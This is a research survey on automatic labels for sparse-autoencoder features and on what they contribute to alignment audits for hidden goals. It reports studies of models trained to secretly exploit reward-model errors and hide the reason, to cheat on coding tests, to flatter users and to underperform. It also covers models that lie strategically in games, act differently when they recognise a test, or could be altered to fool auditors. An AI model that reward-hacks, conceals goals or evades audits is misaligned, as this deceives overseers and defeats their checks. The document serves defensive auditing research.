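Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read and compared two labels for each of 100 Gemma features, one from top examples and one from VocabProj, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, such as political events and units of time. In another 23%, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the label from top examples. In the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

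One of the unrelated features had an input label about notable places and organisations and an output label about self-reflection and purpose. TokenChange gave the same feature an output label about the word "general". When two output labels for one feature differ this much, the mismatch with the input label may come from a bad output label.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, repeated this kind of comparison with more carefully tested labels. They built an AI agent that writes an input label, an output label and a sentence connecting them, then tests all three and revises whichever fails, for up to ten rounds. An input label must fit text that activates the feature and exclude closely related text that doesn't. To test an output label, the agent changes the feature's activation on text where the feature is already active and records which next tokens' scores rise or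 fall.

An output label's score rises with the gains it covers and falls with any losses it wrongly covers. A label needs a score of 0.5 to pass. Suppose a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. "Affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 units of gain and scores 0.83. "Words describing animals" covers the same gains but also covers "fierce", so it scores 0.67.

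Of 250 features from Gemma 2 2B, 215 got passing labels both for what activates them and for what they do. Liu and colleagues sorted these 215 into three groups, which roughly match those in the earlier comparison.

| Relation between the two labels | Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 100 features | Liu and colleagues, 215 features |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 41% | 29% |
| Different but connected | 46% | 64% |
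| No clear connection | 13% | 7% |

In the first group, a feature active on construction materials promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In the second, a feature active on text about tourism promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai", and one active on the word "alone" promotes "horrible" and "cruel". In the third, a feature active on "progress" promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

The two comparisons agree that input and output labels usually differ but are seldom unrelated. The percentages are much less certain. Two researchers who independently sorted 40 features for Liu and colleagues chose the same group only 70% of the time, because the groups are hard to tell apart. In one published example, a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted" is classed as "different but connected", although it looks much like the masonry feature. The agent also keeps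 looking for a connection until it finds one or runs out of rounds, so it probably puts some features in the second group that belong in the third.

The 41% may also be too high because two matching labels for an early-layer feature could both describe its input. According to Liu and colleagues, VocabProj's words in early layers often resemble the tokens that activate the feature, whatever the feature does to the output. The example of similar labels in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' paper comes from an early layer.

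### From the current word to the next

One would expect a mismatch in the late layers of a language model. At every token, the model has to predict the next one. Early layers can work on what the current token means in its context, but the last few layers have to turn that information into scores for the next token. A late component can therefore be active on one word because another word is likely to follow it.

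This probably explains the feature that is active on business competition and promotes words about war. The word "war" often follows "bidding" in articles about takeovers and "trade" in articles about tariffs. The feature needs to be active on "bidding" or "trade" to help the model predict "war", so its top examples are business articles. Someone who steers the feature sees the predicted word without the business context.

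*Circuit Insights* found more pairs like this with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. One late feature in Gemma 2 2B activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs, and it helps produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". For example, after a sentence in which a new mechanism "is proposed", the model wrote that the mechanism "is based on" something. Other features in the same layer connect a word with the one that usually follows it, such as "apologize" with "for" and "will" with "be".

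To find these effects, the researchers let the model write fifteen tokens after the feature's strongest activation, then calculated how much the feature contributed to each one. Early features rarely contributed directly to any of them, and later features mostly influenced the next token. This calculation treats the rest of the network as fixed, so it is weaker evidence than an ablation, but it measures the feature's contribution in text where the feature is normally active.

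The effects of early features are harder to describe. When Liu and colleagues applied their output test to TokenChange's labels, the average score was 0.11 for the first layer and 0.46 for a layer near the end. Their agent's labels scored 0.64 and 0.73 for the same layers. Early features therefore have effects that a label can describe, but to find them a researcher may have to intervene on text that activates the feature instead of on random prompts.

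Some late features are easy to label from their outputs but hard to label from their inputs. The input label for the "reputation" feature that Paulo and colleagues found scored only 0.6 in a detection test, where guessing scores 0.5.

Conversely, a feature active on a single common word has an obvious input label, but many different words can follow that word, so the feature's outputs may share no theme. If both kinds of feature are common in a layer, features with good input labels will tend to have worse output labels. Paulo and colleagues found a small negative correlation of this sort between fuzzing scores and intervention scores in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B.

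Given this correlation, a researcher who discards every feature with a poor input score will lose some features whose effects are easy to describe. The correlation doesn't show that input labels make wrong predictions about effects, because inputs and outputs had separate labels, each scored on its own test.

### Choosing features to steer

A mismatch causes the most trouble in steering, because people often choose a feature by a label based on what activates it and then expect the model to write about the labelled topic. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score features separately for how well they represent their inputs and how strongly they affect the output. Few features scored highly on both, and those with high input scores tended to appear in different layers from those with high output scores.

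One of their examples is a feature that is active on the token "primary", with a high input score of 0.82. Steering it had no meaningful effect on the text at moderate settings, and at a high setting it made the model repeat "school" over and over. We would expect this effect from a component that helps predict the next word, but it is no use to someone who wants fluent text about primary things or schools. Steering a feature with a high output score of 0.81 produced coherent text on its topic. Features with deception labels have also failed to steer models, as the next section describes.

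Choosing features by how closely their activations track a behaviour has a similar weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the top-ranked features are not the best set for steering. This is perhaps because an SAE can split a concept among several features, so a ranking by activation may pick one and leave out others that would steer about as well.

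Measuring effects first has not always improved steering. Arad and colleagues reported better steering in Gemma 2 9B after they removed features with low output scores. Liu and colleagues tried the same filter on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, using 500 pairs of features and concepts from AxBench, a standard set of steering tests, and found no gain. From their published figures, the filter did about 6% worse than no filter. Many features with high output scores produced text that was less fluent or ignored the instructions.

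The two experiments also used different judges, prompts and rules for setting the steering strength, so model size may not explain the difference. When Liu and colleagues had a language model choose features using both the input and output labels from their agent, the results were 23% better than with no filter. Knowing what effect a feature has and how it relates to the desired concept seems more useful than knowing that the effect is strong.

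### One label for both ends

A single label can sometimes be improved as a description of both what activates a feature and what the feature does. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write a label directly from a feature's decoder direction, which determines the feature's output. They inserted the direction into the explainer model's activations at a placeholder word and asked what the feature represents. During training, the explainer wrote several labels for each feature, another model wrote text to fit each label, and the explainer learned to prefer labels whose text activated the feature strongly.

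They tested the labels on two layers in each of three models, using the input and output tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. These are the averages over the six layers:

| Labels | Passed the input test | Passed the output test |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, written by GPT-4o mini | 57% | 59% |
| Neuronpedia, written by GPT-5 | 71% | 63% |
| SAEExplainer | 74% | 67% |

With a stronger explainer model, Neuronpedia's labels improved by 13 points on the input test but only about 3 on the output test. SAEExplainer's training rewarded only activation, yet its labels scored about 8 points higher on the output test than the GPT-4o mini labels. This may be because it starts from the decoder direction. A third of its labels still failed the output test, so better writing and better training have not removed the mismatch.

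The training also rewards the highest activation among the new texts, which favours labels that describe what activates the feature strongly. A label could improve on both tests and still leave out what the feature responds to at typical levels.

The agent that Liu and colleagues built keeps the two labels separate and adds a sentence to connect them, such as "eligibility cues prompt application actions" for a feature that is active on text about eligibility and promotes "apply" and "file". This tells a reader more than either label alone. The agent uses about 157 times as many language model tokens per feature as TokenChange, so it is more practical for a few hundred features than for millions.

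A connecting sentence can sound convincing without being true, because a language model can find a link between almost any two topics. The judge scores these sentences on whether the connection makes sense and fits the evidence. Two researchers' ratings led to the same pass or fail decision as the judge's at least 92% of the time, but they were also rating whether the connection was plausible, and no one checked whether the model being studied relies on it.

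### When two different labels are both right

An input label and an output label can both be correct even if they name different things. "Business competition" predicts when the feature is active, and "war" predicts which words become more likely. Both labels are correct if the first prediction holds on new text and the second holds on the text where the feature is normally active.

The second condition is easy to miss because steering can make the model write about war in the middle of a recipe, where the feature might never be active on its own. A researcher could ablate the feature on "bidding" in a business article and check whether "war" becomes less likely. If it does, "makes *war* more likely after words like *bidding*" is a better label than one that describes only the input or only the output. If nothing changes, the output label may describe only what happens under strong steering,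 or another component may also promote "war".

A component with several kinds of input may need several such checks. The invented component might promote invitations on bridge names but have no effect at its typical activation on travel writing. "Invitations to visit" would then be the right output label for only a tenth of its active tokens, and finding this out would require ablating the component separately on each group.

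## What labels have contributed to audits for hidden goals

An alignment audit is an investigation into whether a model has goals or habits that it doesn't disclose. An auditor who works with labelled components has three tasks:

1. Find suspicious components among the thousands or millions available.
2. Confirm what those components do.
3. Rule a hidden goal out if the search finds nothing.

Auditors can use labels to search for a hidden goal even if many of the labels are wrong, as long as someone checks the results. Confirming a goal requires evidence of a component's effects, because what activates a component often differs from what it does. Ruling a goal out is hardest, because the labels must identify nearly every relevant component.

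Nobody knows which hidden goals an ordinary model has, if any, so researchers mostly test auditing methods on models in which they have planted one.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which one team gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden goal and four other teams investigated the model.

The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that developers build to imitate human judgement and use to score a chatbot's answers during training. The first team made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly scored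 them highly, so this was good evidence that the model had learned the general goal. The team also trained it never to reveal the reason for its behaviour.

Three of the four auditing teams received the model and a sample of its training data, and the fourth had no access to the data. After an open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Only the three teams with training data answered correctly.

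In the best-performing team, one researcher found the crucial data in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features, reading the training samples on which each feature was most active. One feature's samples discussed errors in reward models. Once a team had found such documents, it could read them for the full list of errors or ask the model for all the information it had on the subject.

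The label was based on the strongest activations, but it contributed little to the audit. The top examples came from the model's own training data, so they led the researcher directly to the documents that had taught the model its goal. If the examples had come from general web text, the researcher might have seen only articles about unfair scoring and moved on.

The feature may not have been necessary either. Anthropic tried an ordinary search tool that ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. When the query was the same sentence, the tool found the crucial documents just as well, probably because the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

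Features were more useful than searching the training data when the auditor had only an odd piece of behaviour to start from. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the training data for similar text finds more recipes. The features active while the model writes the recipe include some about cooking, but also some about reward model errors. Anthropic used the features' top examples to choose which ones to test, then turned the reward model features on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

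The teams also made progress without looking inside the model. When auditors forced it to begin an answer with a private note about what to leave out, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. It also rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10.

The game can't show how much each method contributed, because only four teams took part and only one of them worked without the training data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance and says the work doesn't establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice. It also points out that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model.

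### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them repeat the search many times. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, most of them closer to habits than to goals. Some are obvious, such as flattering every user, and others appear only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

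Each behaviour appears in four models, for 56 models in total. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and then received a weaker or stronger form of training against confessing.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool.

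| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches of prompts where the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of prompts with a forced start to the answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three techniques without the batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

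The three best tools use only the audited model's written responses. Each has a second language model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the responses. The same techniques were no better than chat when the prompts were not batched.

Five tools read or altered the model's activations. On average, they helped with only one of the four kinds of model. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models given the stronger training. SAEs helped little on any kind of model.

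The SAE tool used labels from the company Goodfire, which had trained SAEs on the original Llama model and labeled each feature. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each altered model on 50 fixed prompts and listed the 50 features with the highest activations at each token. They then removed features with labels about syntax, and all the features at any token where the labels had no common theme.

This design may have hidden some useful features. The labels describe what features responded to before the extra training, which could have changed the features' roles. The investigator also couldn't choose which text to examine with the tool, and 50 general prompts might never trigger a behaviour that depends on the situation. In Anthropic's game, for example, features about reward models were active while the model wrote a recipe. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this way of using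 labels than against labels in general.

The labels did help in one case. Some of the models are sceptical of AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. On one such model, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAEs, because labels about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. It succeeded more often with other tools, in 15 runs with each of two of the batch tools and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in free text.

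Relevant labels were not enough to expose another model, which cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. One label mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. Even when a label names the right topic, the auditor has to guess what the model does with it.

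Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may leave clearer traces in a model than goals that arise during ordinary training. Methods that rely on conversation also have limits. In an earlier auditing game that the researchers cite, the models' responses alone weren't enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

### Searching a list of labels

A relevant label can be hard to use even when it exists, because a search may also return many irrelevant ones. Suppose an auditor searches the labels of 100,000 features for words connected with a hidden goal. Five features are relevant, and each has a 40% chance of having a label that matches the search. If 0.5% of the irrelevant features also match, the search will return on average about two relevant features and 500 irrelevant ones.

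| | Features | Share that match | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the goal | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| Irrelevant | 99,995 | 0.5% | 500 |

The auditor gets about 502 matches, of which two are relevant. The chance that the search misses all five relevant features is

$$0.6^5 \approx 0.08$$

or 8%, if the misses are independent.

The five labels may well not fail independently, because one explainer model often writes all of them from the same kind of evidence. For example, all five features might be most active on everyday subjects and respond to the goal only at typical levels. Labels written from top examples would then all miss the goal. In the extreme case where the five labels either all match or all fail, the chance that all of them miss the goal is 60%.

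The 500 false matches are less of a problem than they seem, because an auditor can test 502 features by intervention. Suppose the test recognises 80% of the relevant features and wrongly passes 2% of the others. It leaves about 1.6 relevant features and 10 irrelevant ones, few enough to study closely. But each relevant feature now has only a 32% chance of getting through both stages, so the chance of losing all five rises to

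$$0.68^5 \approx 0.15$$

even if the failures are independent. Labels can therefore be useful for finding a hidden goal and still be weak evidence that a model doesn't have one.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) treats each automatic name as a hypothesis and tests it on examples withheld from the explainer model, on edited prompts, and by intervention. These checks can remove false matches, but they can't recover a relevant feature if a misleading name kept it off the list of candidates.

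### Deception labels and strategic lies

"Deception" is an obvious word to search for in labels. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features with such labels are active when a model lies. The test adapts a party game in which players have secret roles. The model reads an invented record of earlier rounds in which it is the secret leader of one side. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

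They examined some of these lies with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. A feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active, but the game is about secret identities, so that feature might be just as active when a model tells the truth.

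DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, using a control panel from Goodfire with settings from −1 to +1. In one version of the game, the model was secretly the leader of the Slugs but kept claiming to be a Snail, even with these features at their lowest setting. The control panel did work on simpler subjects. For example, turning down a feature labelled as about bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

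These experiments were small, with 2 to 30 games per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The control panel also limited how strongly features could be steered. Stronger settings might have stopped the lying, but they might also have ruined the text, as changes to features connected with the players' identities often did. If the Llama features were inactive during the lies, as the Gemma features mostly were, turning them down would have had little effect, so the failed steering would not be separate evidence that the labels are wrong.

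The features may have been inactive because their labels describe text about deception and not the act of deceiving, a possibility raised in the first section. A model that falsely claims to be a Snail writes an ordinary sentence that doesn't mention lying, so there is no reason to expect a feature for the subject of deception to be active on it.

An auditor could check this by varying the subject and the honesty of the text separately.

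| What the model writes | Feature for the subject of deception | Feature for the act of deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| An honest summary of a fraud trial | Active | Inactive |
| A lie about which team it is on | Inactive | Active |
| An honest answer about which team it is on | Inactive | Inactive |

Comparing the last two rows is especially useful, because the subject is the same and only the honesty changes.

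The experiments also fit other explanations. The SAEs may have no single feature for lying, or the relevant feature may have a label about games or acting. Bluffing may also just be part of playing the game, and could involve different components from lying to protect a hidden goal. A failure to detect bluffing is therefore a reason for caution about deception labels, but it doesn't show that they would miss every kind of lie.

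### A classifier built on 1,598 deception features

Deception features can provide useful information when combined. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, selected 1,598 SAE features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". They recorded each feature's highest, lowest and average activation over an answer, then trained a simple classifier on these values to separate lies from truthful answers.

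Each conversation contained the facts needed to check the answer. In one, a log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the lie denies it.

The classifier had an AUC of 0.903, meaning that a randomly chosen lie had a 90.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. At this AUC, some cut-off must catch at least half of the lies while wrongly flagging no more than 19% of truthful answers.

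An auditor would usually want far fewer false alarms. If the classifier's scores for lies and for truthful answers followed normal distributions of equal width, it would catch about 31% of lies while flagging 1% of truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave also trained a classifier directly on the model's activations, with no features or labels, and it had an AUC of 0.993. Under the same assumptions, it would catch 87% of lies at that false alarm rate, close to the roughly 90% they report.

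This result is compatible with the Secret Agenda study because the classifier learned from 3,250 examples how much weight to give each feature, so it could ignore misleading features or treat a feature's activity as a sign of honesty. A few informative features among the 1,598 might be enough to produce the result. Training the same classifier on 1,598 randomly chosen features would show how much the deception labels contributed.

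The lies also differed because other language models had written the answers, so the classifier used the activations of a model reading a lie rather than telling one to win a game. A feature that responds when an answer contradicts the log would help in this test even if it is inactive when the model itself deceives someone.

When Cundy and Gleave reduced the training set to 300 examples, the classifier that used raw activations was still much better than the one that used features chosen by label. Yet choosing features by label should help most when an auditor has few examples of lies, because the labels supply information that the examples don't.

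### Comparing behaviours before labelling

An auditor can also choose features first and label them afterwards, by comparing activations in two conditions and keeping the features whose activations differ most. The 2025 post *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* applies this approach to small Llama and Qwen models that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad medical advice.

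 The method has four steps:

1. Run the model from before the bad training and the model from after it on the same prompts, and record the average activations just before each answer begins.
2. Subtract the first average from the second, and rank all 131,072 SAE features by how closely their decoder directions match the difference.
3. Keep the top 200, and have Claude label them from their top examples and rate how relevant each one is to misbehaviour.
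4. Steer the features while the model answers 32 questions that each offer a harmful and a harmless option.

The labels, ratings and steering results were then used to pick ten features in each model. Ablating these features made harmful answers much less common, though it did not eliminate them, and the text stayed coherent. This result is better evidence than the steering results that the features matter when the model runs normally.

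One of the Llama features is most active on prompts that ask a chatbot to play an evil character, and Claude's label for it describes attempts to bypass safety rules. Steering this feature made the model itself express a wish for a nuclear disaster, but an auditor who read only the label might think the feature just detects malicious users. Another feature is active on text about abusive relationships, including educational articles, and steering it made the model describe how it would manipulate its subjects if it ruled the world. A feature labelled as responding to harmful text can therefore also produce harmful behaviour.

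The ten features also became stronger, though by less, in a model trained on good data, so part of the difference may come from extra training of any kind. According to the post, OpenAI had independently found similar features in GPT-4o by comparing average feature activations before and after training.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 149 prompts that tempt Llama to trade on inside information. SAE activations separated the responses where Llama made the trade from those where it refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". These features may reflect the difference between making and declining a trade rather than dishonesty. A fairer comparison would use honest and dishonest reports of the same trade.

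In the invented search, suppose that a comparison keeps 200 of the 100,000 features and that each of the five relevant features has an 80% chance of being kept. About four of the 200 would then be relevant, or 2%, compared with 0.4% for the search by label. The chance of missing all five would be 0.03% if the misses were independent. The auditor could also test all 200 features by intervention, whatever their labels.

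The 80% figure depends on having the right comparison, and finding one is the hard part of looking for an unknown goal. Comparing a model before and after a stage of training works only if the goal arose during that stage and the auditor has both versions. Comparing good and bad behaviour requires an example of the bad behaviour.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

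In a prediction test based on such experiments, a language model read a conversation and estimated the chance that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also use a tool that reads the studied model's activations. The SAE tool returned labels for the 15 most active features at up to 32 tokens per call, and the language model could call it up to five times.

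Neither the SAE labels nor the two other tools improved the predictions overall. This held for predictors from three companies, and after an overnight attempt to optimise how the predictors used the tools. The tools improved some answers, but about as often they misled the predictor or left out the relevant information.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs usually included both the concept targeted by the edit and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. A judge found an explicit causal statement in one tool's free-text descriptions of activations for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour. SAE labels seem even less suited to this task, because each one usually names a single concept.

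The test didn't allow steering or ablation because an intervention could nearly reveal the answer. It therefore measures what an auditor can learn by reading labels without testing the features. Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with the benefits of such tools in games with planted behaviours, but the contrast is weaker for SAEs, which helped little in AuditBench.

### Developers' audits in 2026

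Developers now use evidence from inside their own models when they assess them. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the company's researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer of the model and used gradient attribution to look for features that affected its behaviour. Gradient attribution estimates how much a small change in each activation would change the output. Some of the features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

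Choosing features by their estimated effect avoids most of the false matches that come from searching by label, because the auditor reads only the labels of features that seem to matter in a particular case. Those labels can still be wrong, and the auditor still needs to run the model in a situation where the hidden goal affects its behavior.

Auditing a model for hidden goals is difficult if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a November 2026 forum post by cheema, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to cheema, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's recognition of a test to a choice it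 made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

These scores are useful warnings, but cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A judge who connects an internal state to a choice makes the kind of inference that the predictors in Karvonen and colleagues' test found difficult. Repeating the same audit with the awareness suppressed would give more direct evidence of its effect.

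Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. The argument based on the company's alignment assessment supports only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely". The others draw on experience with earlier models, on deliberately adversarial training, and on how the company trained the models in question. The report also lists as a limitation that the models may have more evaluation awareness than the company believes.

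In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". It cites the August report's explanation that uncertainty increased after the disclosure of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

The invented search gives a sense of how much an unsuccessful search by label could add to such a case. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, searches the labels, examines all the matches and finds nothing relevant. If the auditor would recognise any relevant feature on the list and the labels fail independently, the chance of a hidden goal falls to

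$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.08}{0.1 \times 0.08 + 0.9} \approx 0.9\%.$$

If the labels all fail together, the 0.08 becomes 0.6 and the chance of a hidden goal falls only to about 6%. An unsuccessful search could therefore be strong evidence against a hidden goal or almost none, and the auditor can't tell which from the labels alone. Testing the search on models with planted goals would help, but only if real goals are about as hard to find as planted ones. Someone who wants to hide a goal can also cause such failures deliberately by altering a network so that visualisations of its components are misleading.
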